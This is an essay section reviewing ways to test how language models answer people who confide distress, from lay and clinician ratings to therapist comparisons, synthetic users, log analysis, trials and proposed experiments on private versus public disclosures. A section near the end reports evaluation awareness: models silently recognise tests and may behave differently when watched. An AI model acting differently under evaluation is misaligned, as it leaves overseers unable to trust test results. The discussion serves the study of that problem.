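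Suppose that 100 replies include 30 that endorse, and that these rates apply to whole replies. The lay raters would catch 18 and miss 12. They would also wrongly flag about 10 of the other 70. The share of their flags that are correct is

(sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.098) ≈ 65%

where *p* is the share of replies that endorse and sensitivity is the share of those that raters catch. If a developer threw out every flagged reply and trained on the rest, about one in six of the remaining replies would still endorse. If only 10 of the 100 replies endorsed, fewer than a third of the flags would be correct.

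The 60% is a rough figure based on 18 of 30 judgements about single behaviours, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The clinical raters also disagreed among themselves, which suggests that endorsement is hard to define, so the lay raters may not have been careless. They identified the persona behind a reply 48% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

Raters didn't prefer the replies that endorsed less. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, they gave the default replies 2.73, the therapist persona's 2.78 and the friend persona's 2.87. A developer who relied on those ratings would have no reason to avoid the friend persona, which endorsed the most.

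### Comparisons with therapists' written answers

A test can also compare a model's answers with those of professionals. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) showed 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists answers to real questions about mental health. For each question, participants saw one answer from a therapist and one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, and were not told that models had written any of the answers.

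Both the public and the therapists generally rated the models' answers higher, including for clarity, support and respect. Yet 76% of the public said they would prefer to ask a human therapist their own mental-health questions, and nobody strongly preferred a model. About a quarter of the therapists would recommend models for general information, but only 4% said they were even somewhat likely to recommend them for the kind of advice given in therapy. These results are compatible because people choosing where to get help also care about things that written answers can't show, such as who is responsible if the advice is wrong.

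The comparison is weak evidence of how therapists talk in private, because the therapists' answers came from Counsel Chat, a public message board. If onlookers make people less responsive, which is the first premise of the mismatch argument, the therapists were probably less responsive there than they would be in private. Their answers were also shorter than the models', with fewer hedges and more use of "I". The raters may have favored longer answers, as raters in other studies seem to have done. Wang and colleagues recruited the raters between November 2024 and January 2025, so the models are old.

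In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, therapists and a model answered messages from fictitious patients in an online course of therapy, a setting closer to private correspondence. Clinicians who didn't know the source of each reply scored the model's and the therapists' replies about equally, with average differences of at most 0.22 on a five-point scale. Their comments showed clearer differences. They called the model's replies polished and empathetic, but sometimes so empathetic that the model failed to challenge the patient. They found the therapists' replies less polished but more concrete and personal.

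Knowing who wrote a response can also change how people rate it. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study in which the models' advantage depended on readers not knowing that a machine had written the text. Blind ratings are therefore better for comparing the text itself, but chatbot users know they are talking to a machine.

### A full session scored on a therapist's scale

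Therapy depends heavily on the bond that therapist and patient build over time, which a single reply can't show. Quartz (2026) cites an analysis of 295 studies, with more than 30,000 patients, in which the strength of that bond was one of the most consistent predictors of whether treatment worked.

Arthur Herbener and colleagues at Aarhus University tested whole therapy sessions in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*. Dolan (2026) reported on the study in August in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*. The researchers invited 65 students with mild or moderate problems, such as worry or perfectionism, to talk to a chatbot for 30 minutes. A second model tracked the time and the conversation, and signalled when the chatbot should move from getting acquainted to exploring the problem, then to trying a technique, and then to finishing.

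Graduate students then scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which supervisors use to assess human therapists. A score of 40 out of 66 counts as competent, and the chatbot reached it in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1. Human therapists averaged 40.3 across 18 studies pooled by Herbener and colleagues, so many of their sessions probably fell below 40 too.

The overall gap was small (0.30 standard deviations). It nearly vanished when the chatbot was compared with only the six best-conducted human studies, and the chatbot did better than the therapists in five studies of medium quality. The result therefore depends at least as much on differences between the human studies as on whether a person or the chatbot responded. The human therapists also saw different clients, and the raters knew they were scoring a machine.

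Scores on individual skills may be more informative than the total. The chatbot was better than therapists at expressing empathy and validating feelings, but had trouble identifying a client's key beliefs, helping clients discover things for themselves and adapting techniques to the person. Scholich et al. (2025) similarly found that other chatbots validated and reassured people but gave directive advice without asking enough questions first.

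Counting the kinds of replies a model gives can reveal problems that an overall score hides. *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy* compared models with human therapists at 7,669 points in therapy transcripts. The therapists asked a question at more than half of these points, but an ordinary model rarely did. Its reply was the same kind as the therapist's only 16% of the time, compared with 43% for a version adapted to therapy. Someone who read only one of the ordinary model's replies might still have found it kind and sensible.

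### What each method can miss

| Method | Who confides | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single posts | A stranger writing for a forum | Comparing many models on identical messages | How people write in private, and everything after the first reply |
| Synthetic help-seekers | Another model | Long or dangerous conversations that nobody should stage with real people | Silences, changes of subject and people who give up |
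| Expert-rated live sessions | A volunteer who knows that researchers will read the transcript | Skill over a whole conversation | Secrets the volunteer keeps back, and severe distress |
| Privacy-preserving analysis of real chats | An ordinary user | What happens in everyday use | Anything the software isn't set to look for, and what the user does next |
| Trials that measure outcomes | A participant who has agreed to take part | Whether people get better | Which replies helped, and rare harms |

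Using synthetic help-seekers, Fonseca and colleagues could present the same seven caregivers to every adviser. This method also lets researchers test a crisis without endangering anyone, as *K-Bench* (2026) does with conversations built from invented case descriptions and rated by clinicians. But a model playing a patient tends to be articulate and to answer what it is asked, while a real person might keep replying "idk" or log off. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, clinicians scored complete sessions with artificial users, and the researchers warn that fluent therapeutic language doesn't guarantee sound clinical judgement, a caution that also applies to the artificial patient's language.

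Live sessions solve that problem, but participants again know that someone else will read what they say. The Aarhus students came in person to a study about therapy, and presumably chose problems they were willing to let researchers read about. A student could easily bring up presentation anxiety, but the man who lied to his family might well have talked about his workload instead. Role-play is even further from private disclosure, because the client has nothing to hide. *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2026), for example, compares models with licensed therapists using transcripts of acted sessions.

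Analysing real chats is the closest researchers can come to observing private conversation without joining it. When OpenAI and Anthropic studied their own logs, software labelled the conversations and researchers worked mostly with totals for large groups. Researchers could use the same approach to count how often a model gives advice before asking anything.

It is hard to know whether the labels are right, because reading the chats to check would defeat the purpose. Fiction is one source of error. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) looked for disclosures in two public collections of chats, and its software had to be instructed to count only statements about the user because the logs often contained invented scenarios and characters. Without that instruction, a novelist drafting a scene about a missed phone call would be labeled the same way as the grieving man. The logs also don't show what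 happens after the user closes the app. Someone who stops writing about their father may feel better, or may have decided that the chatbot was useless.

Only a trial can measure whether people get better, and trials are slow and expensive. The Therabot trial found large improvements but couldn't show whether the expert-written dialogues had caused them. Trials are also too small to detect rare harms. If a harm affects a share *q* of users, the probability that it affects nobody among *n* participants is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This falls below 5% only when *q* is more than about 3/*n*. A trial in which none of 106 users came to harm would therefore be compatible with a harm that affects 2.8% of users, or 28 million people in a billion.

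*Tailored to you* (2026) followed users over time and found that giving the model a memory made them share more opinions and personal experiences. A test of one conversation with a model without memory may therefore miss disclosures that people make only later.

A sensible developer would use several of these methods in order of cost. Tests with posts and synthetic users can eliminate bad versions of a model in a day. Clinicians can then examine whole sessions with the remaining versions, and log analysis can check whether the faults the clinicians found also occur in ordinary use.

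### When a model detects the test

A further problem with every method except log analysis is that the model may recognise the test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. Reading a model's replies for signs of suspicion would therefore miss nearly all cases of evaluation awareness.

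Anthropic has looked for signs of evaluation awareness in the internal activity of its newer models. In 43% of the automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, its reviewers linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic did not report how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another occasion, when an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

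Evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened the internal signs of test awareness. Safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another study it cites, adding or removing statements like "this is probably a test" in the reasoning of open models had at most small effects on their answers. Both results can be right, because a model's stated suspicion may have little to do with the internal signals that affect its reply. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it examined distinguished tests from ordinary use somewhere in their internal activity.

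Whether a model recognises that it is being tested also depends on the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models treated the task as an evaluation less than 5% of the time in experiments on how models respond to hints about a user's preferences. Audits for dangerous behaviour often involve dramatic scenarios, whereas a sad message looks much like ordinary use. A 16-turn conversation that moves neatly from small talk to suicidal thoughts may be easier to recognise as a test.

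None of this research measured how models comfort people, so its relevance here is partly a guess. If a model treats a disclosure as a test, it will probably give the kind of reply that graders tend to reward, a long and thorough one with a helpline number. According to the mismatch argument, training on public text also produces this kind of reply. A test could therefore make a model's replies seem more like a leaflet than they are in ordinary use. It could also hide a tendency to agree with delusions, which would be a worse mistake.

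Testers can check for this by sending the same disclosure in tidy and untidy forms. One version might read like a case description, with an age, an occupation and a clear problem, while the other has typing errors and wanders off the subject. If the replies differ a lot, the tidy version is a poor guide to how the model responds to real disclosures. Models can also make the opposite mistake. In a security test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that real people were part of a simulation. The same mistake about someone in a crisis could have serious consequences.

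### The same disclosure as a post and as a message

None of these methods directly tests the mismatch argument. An experiment could do so by giving models the same disclosure in two forms. In a forum post, the man might write, "Long-time reader, first post. My dad died in March and my whole family thinks I was in the room. I'd gone home to sleep and I ignored the hospital's call. Thanks for reading, everyone." In a private message, he might write, "Can I tell you something? Dad died in March and my whole family thinks I was in the room. I'd gone home to sleep and I ignored the hospital's call."

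The post and the message state the same facts, and neither asks for advice. People should write both versions, because a model asked to turn posts into messages would probably make them more formal. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models that rewrote personal stories used fewer contractions and less first person. Those changes would remove some of the differences the experiment depends on.

The researchers would also need people to answer the same disclosures, half of them believing that anyone could read their reply and half that only the writer would. This would supply the missing evidence for the first premise as well. A simple measure is the share of replies that ask the man something about what happened:

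adaptation = share asking in private − share asking in public

Researchers could calculate the same difference for the number of suggestions, or for the number of words before the first one. If the mismatch argument is right, people will adapt clearly, while models will hardly adapt and will answer both versions the way people answer in public. If people don't adapt, the first premise is doubtful. If models adapt as much as people do, the third premise is wrong about those models, and tests that use forum posts exaggerate the problem. If a model answers both versions alike but resembles neither group of people, the likelier explanation is a default style learned in post-training.

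If 20% of replies to posts and 30% of replies to messages contained such a question, the experiment would need only about 290 disclosures in each form to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could also state the setting outright ("this is a private chat") for half of each group. That would show whether a model fails to notice that a message is private, or notices but answers in the same way.

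Two published experiments resemble this design. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, such as which of two countries has the more interesting culture. The models chose either with no stated task or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Changing the task significantly changed the models' country preferences in 37% of comparisons, a far larger effect than rephrasing the question had. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, and the smallest Llama model was the least sensitive.

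So the kind of text a model is writing can affect its judgements. But none of the five settings was a private conversation, and in the Reddit setting the models wrote the post, whereas a confidant would have to answer it. The tasks also differed in format and point of view, not just in audience.

The other experiment, *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026), gave eight models 604 ambiguous social situations, either alone or with a statement that the narrator had depression or social anxiety. The models offered more emotional support when the message mentioned either condition, especially depression. This shows that adding a personal detail to an otherwise identical message changes how models respond, but the experiment didn't vary who could read the message.

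### Different pretraining text, identical post-training

Researchers can reword a disclosure to see whether a model adapts, but this doesn't show why it does or doesn't. To test whether public training text is the cause, they would have to train several models from scratch on different mixtures of text and then give them all the same post-training.

The experiment would need at least three training mixtures. The first would contain only public writing, such as news and reference pages. The second would replace a small part of that text, perhaps 5%, with private conversation. The third would replace the same amount with public conversation, such as interviews and panel discussions. Without the third, researchers couldn't tell whether a better result from the second came from the privacy of the conversations or from features of conversation in general, such as short turns and frequent questions.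 Each mixture would also need several training runs, because two models trained on the same text can differ by chance.

Post-training matters too, because if it included thousands of emotional conversations, it might erase any differences that pretraining had produced. The researchers should therefore test the models at three points: after pretraining, after brief training on neutral tasks to make them follow instructions, and after ordinary preference training. If the models differed at the first two points but not the third, the pretraining text would affect how base models respond but not how finished assistants do. If they still differed at the third point, that would be the best evidence yet for the causal part of the third premise.

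Myntti and colleagues have already trained models on different mixtures of registers, but they tested them on knowledge and reasoning. Repeating their work with private disclosures as the test would not take an enormous budget. Training a model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so a model with 1.71 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens needs about 10²¹ operations, or around a month's work for one high-end processor. Doing this at the scale of a leading assistant would cost vastly more, and a model as small as theirs might be too weak to comfort anyone, whatever its training data.

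Private text would be harder to get than computing power. If it made up 5 per cent of 100 billion tokens, 5 billion tokens of it would be needed. The 26,000 messages in the Therabot trial came to about a million tokens if they averaged 30 words each. Collecting enough would therefore take about 5,000 such trials, and every participant would have to consent. Film scripts and published letters could supply only part of what is needed.

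A more practical version would take an existing base model and continue pretraining one copy on a few million tokens of volunteered private conversation and another on the same amount of public conversation. Comparing the two can test whether a small amount of private text changes how the model answers a disclosure, and whether that change survives post-training, though it can't show how the original training text shaped the model.
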